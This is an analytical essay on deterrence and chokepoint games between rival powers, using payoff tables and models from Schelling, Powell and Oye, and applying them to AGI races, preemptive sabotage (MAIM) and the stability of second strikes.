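# Two rivals with a decisive capability and one shared chokepoint: when deterrence holds and when the passage stays open

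## The situation, and the games used to describe it

Two rival powers sometimes acquire, at about the same time, a weapon or other capability that would let either ruin or subdue the other. Rivals may also depend on the same route or supply, which one or both of them could cut. When both are true of the same pair, whether either side attacks is probably linked to whether either side closes the passage. A side that has lost its supplies has less to lose from a war, and a side that expects a war has more reason to seize supplies early.

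The two rivals are A and B. A *decisive capability* is one that would let its sole holder defeat or dominate the other. A *chokepoint*, or passage, is a route or supply that both rivals need, that is hard to replace, and that at least one of them can close. A strait such as Hormuz is one example, and a mineral that comes from only a few refineries would be another. In *selective closure*, the side that closes the passage shuts its rival out but keeps using it. In *indiscriminate closure*, nobody can use the passage, including the side that closed it.

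Dependence on a passage causes trouble even between rivals that are content with the status quo. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, pointed out that countries that cannot supply themselves seek control of their supplies because they need them in wartime and no international authority can guarantee access. He thought this partly explained Japan's drive into China and Southeast Asia before the Second World War. The means of protecting supplies also frighten other states. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size inevitably threatened any state with trade to lose, because a force that can keep a passage open can, to a large extent, also close it.

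In *mutual deterrence*, each side holds back because it expects that attacking would bring ruin on itself. Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960) that this depends on whether either side could destroy the other's ability to strike back by striking first, so equal arsenals do not guarantee it. (Retaliation by forces that survive a first attack is called a *second strike*.) He illustrated this with two gunmen in the Old West. Either man could kill the other with a revolver and might survive himself, so each had a reason to draw first and knew that the other did too. If both had been sure of living long enough to shoot back with steady aim, neither would have gained anything by drawing first. Two rivals with identical decisive capabilities may therefore be fairly safe from each other or in mortal danger, depending on whether each could still retaliate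 after a first strike.

### What each side chooses

Each side chooses whether to strike and whether to close the passage. A can close the passage without striking, and B can strike while traffic is still moving through it.

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what somebody else chooses. Its central idea is the *Nash equilibrium*, named after the mathematician John Nash. This is a pair of choices where neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. A game may have several equilibria, or one that both players dislike. Two sides can be stuck in a bad equilibrium for years because both must change their choices to get out.

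Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, defines a threat for his students as a pledge to make an opponent worse off if it acts against one's wishes. A threat that works need not be carried out, but if it fails, the threatener must either carry it out, at some harm to itself, or back down. An opponent who expects it to back down will ignore the threat. A *credible threat* is one that the opponent believes the threatener would carry out. Slantchev also separates deterrence (don't do it) from compellence (undo it, or do something else). A deterrent threat such as "Do not close the strait" can stand for decades without a deadline, but a compellent one such as "Reopen the strait" needs a date, or the closer will simply stall. Deterrent threats are vulnerable to what Slantchev calls salami tactics, which are steps too small to set off the response. In a passage, a rival might impose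 an inspection, then a fee, then a delay of some weeks, with no single step amounting to a closure.

The *discount factor* is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a player gives to the next period relative to this one. With a factor of 0.9, a payment due next period counts for 0.9 of its value now, and one due the period after counts for 0.81. A steady income of x per period, starting now, is worth x(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ...) = x/(1 − 0.9), or 10x. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Nash noticed in the early 1950s that a fixed rate of discounting is equivalent to a fixed chance that the game will end after each round. A factor of 0.9 can therefore describe either an impatient player or a perfectly patient one who sees a one-in-ten chance, every period, that the arrangement will collapse.

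### A small model of the passage

A numerical model makes the later arguments easier to check. Its numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic rather than estimated from a real strait or supply chain. In each period, A and B each choose whether to leave the passage open or close it selectively. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

| | B leaves it open | B closes it |
|---|---|---|
| **A leaves it open** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
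| **A closes it** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The discount factor is 0.9, so a passage that stays open for good is worth 30 to each side, and one that both keep closed is worth 10.

A successful disarming strike, which leaves the victim unable to retaliate, is worth 50 to the striker, and ruin is worth −100. Both are totals for the whole future, on the same scale as the 30. A side would therefore strike if it were certain of disarming its rival, since 50 is more than 30, and hold back if it were certain of ruinous retaliation. Real rivals are certain of neither, and the odds that would make a strike worthwhile must be calculated separately.

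In the passage table, whatever B does, closing the passage raises A's payoff by 1 (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0) and lowers B's by 3. Leaving it open therefore amounts to giving up 1 so that the rival gets 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same structure with two people who each prefer the other's cap to their own. Both would gain from a swap, but each would gain more by taking the other's cap and keeping his own.

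### Three orderings of the same table

The model's payoffs make the passage a *prisoner's dilemma*. In the story behind the name, a prosecutor separates two suspects and offers each a deal. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would do better if they both kept quiet than if they both confessed. Each player's ranking of the four outcomes defines the game, and a different ranking gives a different game. Here, A's ranking from best to worst is closing the passage alone, both leaving it open, both closing it, and leaving it open while B closes it. The table below gives A's payoffs, using the same four numbers throughout, and B's payoffs mirror them. Only the top row is part of the model.

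| Game | Both leave open | Only A closes | Both close | Only B closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Chicken | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, the sole equilibrium is for both rivals to close the passage. Each then gets 1, although both could have had 3 by keeping it open. Taking turns at exclusive use also falls short of 3, since 4 in one period and 0 in the next averages 2.

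*Chicken* takes its name from two drivers who race toward each other down the middle of a road, each hoping the other will swerve. W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* describes it as the prisoner's dilemma with the order of the two worst outcomes reversed, so that a collision is the worst result. This ordering would suit a passage that would be wrecked if both sides closed it, for instance because each had mined it against the other. The game has two equilibria in which each side makes a definite choice. Either A closes the passage and B tolerates it, or the reverse. Each side prefers the equilibrium in which it closes the passage.

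That gives both sides a motive to commit first. Slantchev analyzes a crisis game with this ordering, where winning the standoff is worth 1, mutual restraint 0, backing down −1 and disaster −5. In the equilibrium he finds most plausible, each side escalates 20 percent of the time, disaster follows 4 percent of the time, and each side's average payoff is −0.2. If one side can first visibly destroy its own option of backing down, the other gives way and the committed side gets 1. If both sides do this, the result is disaster. A closure that the side imposing it cannot quickly undo might work in the same way.

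In the *stag hunt*, which comes from Rousseau, hunters can trap a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, and any of them can leave to chase a rabbit. Each hunter most wants a share of the stag. These preferences would fit a passage that is worth more shared than seized, perhaps because the rival's traffic helps pay for its upkeep. The game has two equilibria, one in which both rivals leave the passage open and one in which both close it, and the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. With the numbers above, A does better by leaving the passage open only if it thinks the chance that B will do the same is above one half.

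In chicken with these numbers, the threshold is also one half, but A does better to *close* the passage if it thinks B is more likely than not to leave it open. An unconditional promise from B to keep the passage open would therefore lead A to keep it open too in a stag hunt, but encourage A to close it in chicken. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, the promise would make no difference. Advice to reassure the rival or to look tough is of little use until we know which ordering of payoffs applies.

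Even in the stag hunt, cooperation depends on more than trust. Jervis observes that a hunter who will starve if he misses today's meal is likely to go after the rabbit, even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions. A side that can survive being cheated can wait and see what the other does. Large reserves of whatever comes through the passage would give it time to wait.

Governments sometimes reason in this form, though not always completely. Jervis reproduces a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum ranks three cases: Britain builds alone, Russia builds alone, or both build and end up no better off after spending a good deal of money. It recommends building but omits the fourth case, in which neither builds.

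A more basic objection is that these games may be the wrong ones. Wagner (2014, first printed in 1983), in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, argued that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of the conflicts that scholars use them to explain. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, turned this warning into a rule of diagnosis. An analyst who sees conflict should first suspect *Deadlock*, in which at least one side prefers mutual hostility to mutual restraint. An analyst who sees cooperation should first suspect *Harmony*, in which nobody had anything to gain by cheating. The same checks apply to a passage. If B has a good *bypass*, a substitute route or supply, it may prefer the passage closed to everyone, and no strategy of reciprocity will then keep it open. If A earns more from B's traffic than it could gain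 by stopping it, the passage will stay open, but not because of deterrence.

### Strikes, and games that repeat

The payoffs for striking can be ordered differently from those for closing the passage, and even from those for arming. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay about competition between AI developers, illustrates this with nuclear weapons. It describes building them as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that a weapon costs 1 and lets its sole owner take 2 from the other side. Each side then builds whatever the other does, and both end up 1 poorer. The essay describes using the weapons as a stag hunt, provided that each side can retaliate after an attack but a first strike would weaken the retaliation. It puts mutual restraint at 0 and striking a rival who holds at −2. If the rival is going to strike anyway, striking too yields −4 and holding yields −5. Each side therefore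 does better to hold if the other holds and to strike if the other strikes. With perfectly secure retaliation the game would become Harmony, though the essay expresses doubt that any real second strike is that secure. The payoffs are invented, as they are in the passage model, and the result depends on their order.

The choices also differ in whether they recur. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked on game theory at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times, and the pair did not settle into constant defection. Oye explains that repetition can help because a player who expects more rounds must weigh the gain from cheating now against the cooperation it will lose later. This favours restraint in both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. In chicken, repetition may do the reverse, since a driver who refuses to swerve today gains a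 reputation that will make others swerve tomorrow. Answering like with like can offset this, but only if each side can tell whether the other has cheated, which is difficult in the slow squeeze of inspections and fees.

Repetition also requires that one round leave the next largely unchanged, and Oye thinks this condition is quite restrictive in practice. Ordinary use of a passage seems to meet it, since a ship that gets through today will face roughly the same strait next month. A surprise attack doesn't meet it when the attacker has the advantage, because the attack changes the options and payoffs in everything that follows. A state considering such an attack is therefore close to playing the game only once. Either A or B can end their repeated game over the passage by striking. Oye notes that players discount future gains partly because a change in the game may interrupt them, and the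 possibility of a strike creates that risk.

Scholars have mostly studied deterrence and shared access separately. Deterrence theory, from Schelling to Robert Powell, deals with the choice between striking and holding. Powell applied later advances in game theory to first-strike advantages and limited retaliation. Whether the passage stays open is a question of shared access, which is studied in work on repeated games and in the economics of complementary monopoly, where a user needs permission from several separate owners at once, such as two toll-keepers on one river. Oye and his co-authors used the same set of games to examine military and economic rivalries, but as separate cases. He comes closest to joining them in a remark on "issue linkage", the tactic of combining dissimilar games to change what each side stands to gain. An account of one rivalry that contains both choices has to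 draw on both literatures, and it is most open to doubt where it combines them.

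## What it takes for two rivals to arrive together

Two rivals will almost never gain a decisive capability on the same day. The United States tested its first atomic bomb in 1945 and the Soviet Union tested one in 1949, so the United States had a monopoly for four years. The *arrival lag* is the time between the first rival's gaining the capability and the second's. A lag counts as a tie if it is shorter than the time the leader needs to turn its lead into victory. A four-year lag is therefore a tie if the leader needs five years, but even a week's lag is too long if the leader needs only a day.

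### How long a lead has to last

Suppose that preparing a winning attack takes 6 months, counted from the day a side gains the capability, and that building a complete defence also takes some months. The leader wins if its attack is ready before the laggard's defence. The laggard starts later by the length of the lag, so the leader's condition is

attack time < lag + defence time.

The laggard may decide to attack instead. The lag delays its attack but not the leader's defence, so it can beat a leader that is only defending itself if

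lag + attack time < defence time.

The table works through four cases, counting months from the day the leader arrives.

| Defence time | Lag | Leader attacks | Laggard attacks | Who could win by attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 month | attack in month 6, defence in month 5 | attack in month 7, defence in month 4 | Neither |
| 4 months | 3 months | attack in month 6, defence in month 7 | attack in month 9, defence in month 4 | Leader only |
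| 10 months | 1 month | attack in month 6, defence in month 11 | attack in month 7, defence in month 10 | Either |
| 10 months | 5 months | attack in month 6, defence in month 15 | attack in month 11, defence in month 10 | Leader only |

With a four-month defence and a six-month attack, the leader can win only if the lag exceeds two months, the difference between the two times. Any shorter lag produces a tie in which neither side can defeat the other. If defence takes longer than attack, no lag is short enough to produce such a tie. With a ten-month defence and a one-month lag, for example, both sides have the capability, but each could defeat a rival that was only defending itself. Each therefore has a reason to hurry, and the leader's attack would be ready first.

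A laggard with a secure nuclear second strike already has a defence, so its defence time is in effect zero. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon doubts that artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can match people across most kinds of task) would take that protection away.

The two sides may not know which of them is ahead. With the four-month defence and the three-month lag, suppose one side thinks it is equally likely to be ahead or behind. Its attack would succeed only if it is ahead, so it has an even chance of failing. That is a reason for restraint, but uncertainty can also be dangerous. Sarah Kreps, writing in the same collection, thinks the main danger is a long ambiguous period before anybody has AGI, when states may misjudge each other's progress and intentions. She thinks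 a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage objects that speed is itself the danger, because competitors skip work on safety and security to keep up. Their disagreement depends partly on whether a fast race could also be open, which seems doubtful if each side fears that showing its progress will invite an attack.

The attack time also includes the time a government takes to decide, and some governments will never decide to attack. Gwern, in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, asks people who favour racing to AGI what they would do with a lead of a year or two. The leader could hack the rival's programme, seek international approval for air strikes on it, or buy the rival off with a licence. It could also do nothing and enjoy a year of fast growth until the rival's own systems come online. In that case the leader has gained only a delay, perhaps a shorter one than it expected, because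 its success shows the rival that AGI can be built and reveals a good deal about how to build it.

Gwern cites the American atomic bomb as a precedent. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured bombing Moscow at once, and Gwern grants that this could in theory have preserved the American monopoly, but it was never going to happen. In the table's terms, the American attack time was infinite, so the Soviet Union still tied despite lagging by four years.

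The Soviet Union could catch up because the American lead did not speed up further American progress. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that a lead in AI might. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney had questioned whether one country could pull decisively ahead, since the United States and China were probably only months apart in 2025. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a country might leave its rivals far behind if it achieved an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human researchers. They quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on the possibility of doing a decade of research in a year, or in a month. A three-month lag would amount to two and a half years of work at the old pace in the first case, and thirty years in the second.

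Delaney argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that no definite line separates artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that exceeds human ability in every strategically important domain, from the systems just short of it. Reaching ASI a week earlier therefore gives no decisive advantage if the rival stays almost as capable. A laggard may keep up by stealing the leader's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. It might still lack the computing power to make full use of them, so the supply of chips is one cause of the lag.

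### Why the side ahead may not wait

Even if the lag between two rivals looks short enough for a tie, one may strike before the gap closes. The strike is *preemption* if that side thinks an attack on it is imminent, and *prevention* if it expects its rival to be stronger later, even if nobody is planning an attack now.

War is destructive, so some peaceful division should leave both sides better off than fighting would. This makes preventive war hard to explain. Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, reports that research on why the two sides fail to agree on such a division emphasizes two explanations, that they lack information about each other or that they cannot commit themselves to keeping a deal.

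Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, explained how the second difficulty produces war. One side is strong now but will weaken relative to the other. To avoid a fight, the weaker side must promise the stronger at least as much over time as the stronger could win by force today. But once the weaker side has grown strong, it can get better terms and may break the promise. If the shift in power is large and rapid enough, it is certain to want to. The side that is strong now foresees this and fights while it still has the advantage, even if neither side is mistaken about anything.

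The passage model shows why both the size and the speed of the shift matter. An open passage yields the two sides a combined 6 per period, or 60 over the whole future at a discount factor of 0.9. Suppose A has the decisive capability and B does not, so A could disarm B for certain with a strike worth 50 to A. B faces ruin and would accept almost any division, so it offers A 5 out of every 6 permanently, which is also worth 50. But next period B will have the capability and a secure second strike, and it will then insist on its usual 3. The most B can actually give up is the whole 6 today. A would then get 3 per period from tomorrow on, which is worth 0.9 × 30 = 27 today. The total of 33 is less than the 50 A gets from striking, so A strikes.

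Suppose the same shift takes fifteen periods. Each period, the future share that B can insist on becomes worth 2 more, until it reaches 30, and A's gain from striking falls by 2. A can then take the entire 6 in each of the first ten periods. B accepts this because even at the start its later share is worth about 7 to it, which is far better than ruin. A has a reason to wait because peace is worth about 53 to it, more than the 50 it could get by striking.

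In this example, A will refrain from striking only if B's future share, discounted to the present, is worth no more than 10, the difference between the 60 the passage yields and the 50 A could seize. The share is worth 27 under the sudden shift and 7 under the slow one. Postponing a sudden shift does not help, because if B were going to acquire everything at once ten periods from now, A would have the same reason to strike in the ninth.

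Two rivals can pass through two dangerous periods on their way to a tie, with a different side's position getting worse in each. Before either has the capability, the laggard may fear that the leader is about to move permanently out of reach, and be tempted to act before that happens. Once the leader has the capability, it has a monopoly to lose and a reason to act before the laggard catches up.

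Powell argues that the same mechanism lies behind preventive war, attacks that exploit a first-strike advantage, and fights over things that affect future bargaining power, such as Czechoslovakia during the Munich crisis and the Golan Heights in 1967. A chokepoint looks like another example of the last type, since whoever holds it will have more leverage in the next dispute. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) explain that first strikes fit the mechanism because a side that does not strike first lets its opponent do so, which amounts to a large and rapid shift of power against it.

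They also criticize the theory for failing to explain how fighting solves the problem unless it destroys one of the two states. If both survive the war, the promise may still be untrustworthy. This criticism matters less if the winner can disarm the loser for good, as the word "decisive" implies, and more if the loser can rebuild.

All this depends on what governments believe about the coming shift. Karl Mueller, in his chapter of Kreps and colleagues, warns that leaders may attack to stop a rival's breakthrough even if the disarming strike they fear is technically impossible. The rival can protect its facilities, threaten retaliation, or offer reassurance, for instance by sharing technology. Threats of retaliation do little to deter sabotage that nobody can trace. Reassurance faces the problem Powell describes, because a promise the rival makes now must still bind it once it is dominant.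 To make such a promise binding, Delaney considers instructing American AI systems not to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any successor without the same safeguard, but he suspects that the United States would be reluctant to bind itself so tightly.

### Racing into a shared disaster

So far the danger of a lead has come from what its owner might do with it. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers a capability that may also ruin both sides by accident. Two AI powers compete to deploy AGI. The first to do so pays a cost I. With probability π its system is *aligned*, meaning that it does what its makers intend, and the leader collects a prize worth V. With probability 1 − π the system is not aligned, and both sides suffer a loss of D. If the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are

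leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D

The follower gets no prize but still bears its share of the disaster. A side deciding whether to go first compares the two lines. The disaster term is the same in both and cancels, so going first is better whenever V exceeds I/π, however large D is.

With I = 1, D = 100 and π = 0.5, a side will deploy once the prize V exceeds 2, but its expected payoff from deploying is positive only when V exceeds [I + (1 − π)D]/π, which is 102. Tan calls the range between these values the *suicide region*. At V = 20, for example, the leader can expect −41 and the follower −50, so each side prefers to lead even though it expects a loss. If D doubles to 200, the upper limit rises to 202 but the lower limit stays at 2, so a worse disaster widens the suicide region without slowing the race.

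Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. In that setting π is the chance that a first strike succeeds, D is the cost of failure and I is the cost of acting. A side that waits survives, so its payoff is about 0. The disaster term now appears only in the attacker's payoff and has nothing to cancel against. A strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds

V* = [I + (1 − π)D]/π.

With I = 1 and D = 100, the threshold is 102 when π is 0.5 and 910 when π is 0.1. More destructive weapons raise it, and so do forces that are harder to destroy in a first strike. The formula is the same as the one for the upper limit of the suicide region. The two games differ only in what happens to a side that waits. That side is safe in the nuclear standoff, but in Tan's race it is still exposed to a disaster caused by its rival.

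That result depends on the strong assumption that the rival will go ahead if you don't. Suppose instead that both sides might hold back, in which case each gets 0. At V = 20, a side that expects its rival to hold back will do the same, because 0 is better than −41. If it expects its rival to deploy, it will try to deploy first, because −41 is better than −50. The game is now a stag hunt, and D is again a good reason for restraint.

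Tan acknowledges this possibility. In a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), mutual restraint is stable when the loss from misalignment exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that the model describes a choice made before the race begins, whereas in a race already under way the rival's acceleration is a given. This is a fair description of some races, but it rules out by assumption the possibility that both sides could stop. I/π is therefore best read as the threshold for a side that no longer expects its rival to hold back.

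Matters get worse if each side thinks its own system is more likely to be aligned than its rival's. Tan shows that going first then has an added benefit, equal to D times the difference between the two probabilities. With D = 100 and I = 1, a difference of one percentage point is enough to offset the entire cost of acting. Such a side would race even for a prize worth nothing, just to keep the technology from a rival it considers less careful, and it would deploy sooner the more it feared disaster.

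Tan's main way of changing the prize is to guarantee the follower a share of it, S. The point at which a side deploys then becomes I/[(1 − 2S)π]. With the same numbers, a 25 percent share raises that point only from 2 to 4, and a 40 percent share raises it to 10. The suicide region closes when the share reaches about 49.5 percent. A rival that can count on arriving soon afterwards and getting nearly half the benefits has little reason to rush, but a much smaller share will have little effect. Tan also proposes making the deployer post a large sum that it forfeits if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. Full correction would require a liability of twice D, which Tan concedes nobody could post for a global catastrophe.

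Better information can make the race safer or more dangerous. The leader can take its time over safety if monitoring proves that the rival is years away, but a laggard that sees the leader is nearly ready may deploy an unsafe system in self-defence. Tan calls this second effect "breakout" instability. Because of it, a close race that both sides can see clearly may be calm for years and then turn dangerous just before the finish. Tan recommends pairing verification with a shared prize.

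### Sabotage before either side arrives

Both sides may also fail to arrive, at least for a while, because each wrecks the other's attempt. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed this as both a forecast and a policy, called *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM). If a state makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, and the expectation of sabotage discourages the bid. The name echoes nuclear mutual assured destruction, but the sabotage is not retaliation, since it comes before the dangerous capability exists. It is closer to prevention, in the sense used here, than to the preemption Hendrycks and Khoja describe, because the saboteur is acting against a future advantage and may face no attack in the meantime.

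The case for it begins with how exposed AI projects are. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the most advanced systems depend on data centres so large and hot that they are hard to bury. They add that security at most AI companies is lax and that rivals could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. Defending against these threats would take time and effort that a racing state wants to put into research. States would start with mild interference and go further if the rival persisted. Delaney describes a possible sequence, from cyberattacks on training runs, through covert sabotage and assassinations of researchers, to missile strikes and finally nuclear detonations high in the atmosphere to destroy electronics.

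Delaney breaks the forecast into three claims, with the United States in the lead and China as the saboteur. He gives about a 70 percent chance that China will expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to disempower it almost totally. If it does, he gives about a 60 percent chance that China will sabotage American AI and delay it by at least six months. If that happens too, he gives about a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives roughly 25 percent.

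The same arithmetic gives a 42 percent chance that China carries out serious sabotage (0.7 × 0.6). In two-fifths of those cases the United States does not back down, which leaves about a 17 percent chance of serious sabotage against a country that keeps going or hits back. These are one analyst's judgments, and they depend on each other. Delaney notes that China will be less inclined to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. Still, anyone who finds the 25 percent persuasive as a case for deterrence has to accept the 17 percent too, because both come from the same estimates.

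He gives three reasons for doubt. First, China may believe that it can follow closely enough to avoid being dominated, and so have no need to attack. A short expected lag therefore makes sabotage less likely and a tie more likely. Second, the United States could use salami tactics, expanding its computing capacity a little at a time. Third, missile strikes carry a special risk, because the United States apparently could not recognize a strike by China's long-range missiles as non-nuclear.

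*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, takes this last difficulty further, arguing that the basic threat is not credible because neither country could carry out the necessary attacks without nuclear weapons. This probably underrates slower methods, such as a series of cyberattacks and cut cables, which might delay a project by six months without destroying it. But the objection is serious for anyone who expects the threat to deter a determined rival for years.

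Sabotage also requires knowing when to act. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, a 2025 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that states will often get this wrong. They can most easily count chips, data centres and computing power, but progress also comes from better algorithms and more efficient training. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost much less than leading American ones, and senior American officials said they were surprised. Progress may also come in bursts too fast for intelligence agencies to follow, and a dozen or more laboratories are hard to watch at once. Spying can itself provoke a crisis, particularly since the methods that reveal a rival's progress can also be used to steal it.

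Mistakes could go in either direction. In the commentary's examples, the United States sees China stockpiling chips for an ordinary national cloud service and attacks for no reason, or it overlooks a new model architecture and loses everything. The second mistake looks so disastrous that a frightened government may prefer to risk the first. Its rival can work this out and may attack early to avoid being attacked, which turns prevention into preemption.

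Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs are problems of any race to superintelligence, with or without their proposal. They would reduce these problems through inspections, verified locations for chips, and continuing talks about which activities will provoke a response. They name the intelligence recursion as the main such activity. They don't think the line has to be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems keen to test how destructive it would have to be. Early, limited sabotage can also serve as a warning. They say that most projections give a recursion months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act.

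The reply is right that refusing to plan for sabotage does not remove the motive for it, but it defends the plan's stability less well. A government that cannot see what its rival is doing will make the same mistakes whether the race or the doctrine is to blame. The proposed remedy is greater openness, but in Tan's race, openness near the finish can set off the sprint that sabotage was meant to prevent. Much also depends on the timing estimate. If a recursion took a year, states could notice it, argue about it and try mild measures first, whereas a recursion of a few weeks would force them to choose between severe measures and none.

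*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper (Root, 2026), derives mutual sabotage in a different way. It first models the United States and China as players in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Economic growth is highest if both cooperate, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other. This can happen even if neither side is about to win, and the sabotage may not deter anything.

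Root then adds complications one at a time. The prospect of "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs and the possibility of a preemptive strike both intensify the competition. Surprisingly, repeating the game also makes matters worse. A race may fail Oye's condition that one round leave the next largely unchanged, because an advantage gained in one round carries over. A player who shows restraint now may therefore be too weak to punish cheating later.

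The last version of Root's model adds dangers that accumulate over time and threaten both countries, including misuse, misaligned systems and the spread of the technology to others. These could create conditions for cooperation. In Tan's game a shared danger has no such effect, because neither side can avoid it by waiting. The two results are compatible if joint restraint would reduce the danger in Root's model. A government that believes it would has a reason to let its rival keep pace, but one that expects the rival to press on regardless has a reason to sabotage it or reach the capability first.

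## When neither side gains by striking first

Suppose that both rivals now have the decisive capability. In the passage model, a first strike disarms the victim with probability p, and the striker collects 50. Otherwise the victim retaliates and the striker suffers ruin, worth −100. The expected value of striking is therefore

50p − 100(1 − p) = 150p − 100.

Peace with an open passage is worth 30, and striking first is worth 150p − 100, where p is the chance of disarming the rival. A side that expects no attack will therefore hold as long as p is at most 130/150, or about 0.87, so it won't strike even with a four-in-five chance of disarming the rival.

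Fear lowers that bar. Let q be the probability that A assigns to B's being about to strike. If A holds, it gets 30 when the fear proves groundless and −100 when it doesn't:

30(1 − q) − 100q = 30 − 130q.

A does better to strike once 150p − 100 exceeds this, which happens when

q > (130 − 150p)/130.

| Disarming chance p | Value of striking | Fear of attack above which a side strikes |
|---|---|---|
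| 0 | −100 | It never strikes |
| 0.2 | −70 | 77% |
| 0.5 | −25 | 42% |
| 0.8 | 20 | 8% |
| 0.9 | 35 | It strikes without any fear |

At p = 0.5, a side may strike even though it expects heavy losses from it, because waiting looks worse. But at p = 0, it gains nothing by striking first, even if it is certain that an attack is coming.

Two simplifications make striking look better than it probably is. The formula assumes that a side that decides to strike always strikes first, even if its rival was about to attack. If a side in that position struck first only half the time, the thresholds would rise from 42 to 59 percent at p = 0.5, and from 8 to 14 percent at p = 0.8. The model also gives the victim −100 whether or not it can retaliate, although a victim with surviving forces might limit the damage or bargain over how the war ends. Since the victim in the model gains nothing by retaliating,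 deterrence depends on the attacker believing that the victim's commanders would fire anyway.

### Reciprocal fear

A's fear of B depends partly on how much B fears A. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, illustrated this with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot.

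Schelling found that, between players who calculate, a small suspicion on each side does not feed on itself until somebody fires, though intuition suggests it would. He gave each player a known probability of attacking when it should not, whether through irrationality, error or a hidden preference for war. Peace is worth 1 to each player, a successful surprise attack is worth h, suffering one is worth −h, and a simultaneous attack is worth 0. A player holds fire as long as the other's probability of a wrongful attack is below 1 − h.

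With h = 0.5, the limit is one half. If each player has a 20 percent chance of attacking wrongly, holding is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so both hold and the risk from each stays at 20 percent. If one player's chance is instead 80 percent, the other attacks in self-defence. The unreliable player foresees this and attacks too, though its opponent's 20 percent chance alone would not have given it a reason to. Reciprocal fear therefore either adds nothing to the original risk or makes war certain.

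Schelling also gave a general rule that covers the passage model. A player should compare the odds of an attack with a ratio, the loss from attacking needlessly divided by the loss from waiting when it should have attacked. At p = 0.5, a player loses 55 by attacking needlessly (30 versus −25) and 75 by waiting wrongly (−25 versus −100). Odds of 55 to 75 equal a probability of 42 percent, the figure in the table.

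All this assumes that each player knows the other's probability exactly, and that neither gets nervous. Schelling did find a way for fear to compound between rational players, through imperfect warning systems. Such a system can mistake a seagull for an attacking plane, or the reverse. For a given budget, a government can reduce one error only by accepting more of the other. When it grows more afraid of a surprise attack, it responds on less evidence, so it is more likely to attack on a false alarm. Its rival then has more to fear and lowers its own threshold too.

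In a simple version, each side has a 5 percent chance of attacking by mistake when calm, and adds half of what it thinks the other's chance is. Both chances rise to 7.5 percent, then 8.75, and level off at 10. If p is 0.5, the risk of an accident doubles but stays far below the 42 percent at which either side would attack on purpose. If p is 0.8, that threshold is just under 8 percent, and the second rise crosses it. If each side adds all of the other's chance, the risk never levels off.

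A cabinet can behave like a nervous person even if every member is calm. Schelling points out that its members will have different thresholds for voting to attack, so a majority for attacking becomes more likely as the perceived danger rises, particularly if attendance depends on luck. Talking may help if the risks of a wrongful attack are modest and known to both sides. The two could then compare their understanding and agree not to shoot, and, as in the stag hunt, neither would have any incentive to cheat.

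### What has to survive

A low p protects both sides from panic, so it matters what makes p low. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) attacked the belief, then common in Washington and London, that two nuclear powers automatically deter each other. He wrote that a country can match its rival's bombers and missiles one for one and still be unable to strike back, because a single old bomb from an obsolete plane might destroy many modern weapons on the ground.

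The journalist Richard Rovere claimed that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would be enough to deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles, but he assumed that all ten bombs would reach their targets. Wohlstetter replied that each bomber would have about a one in a million chance of surviving the attack aimed at it, even if the bombers stood at ten separate sites in shelters that could withstand anything outside the bomb crater.

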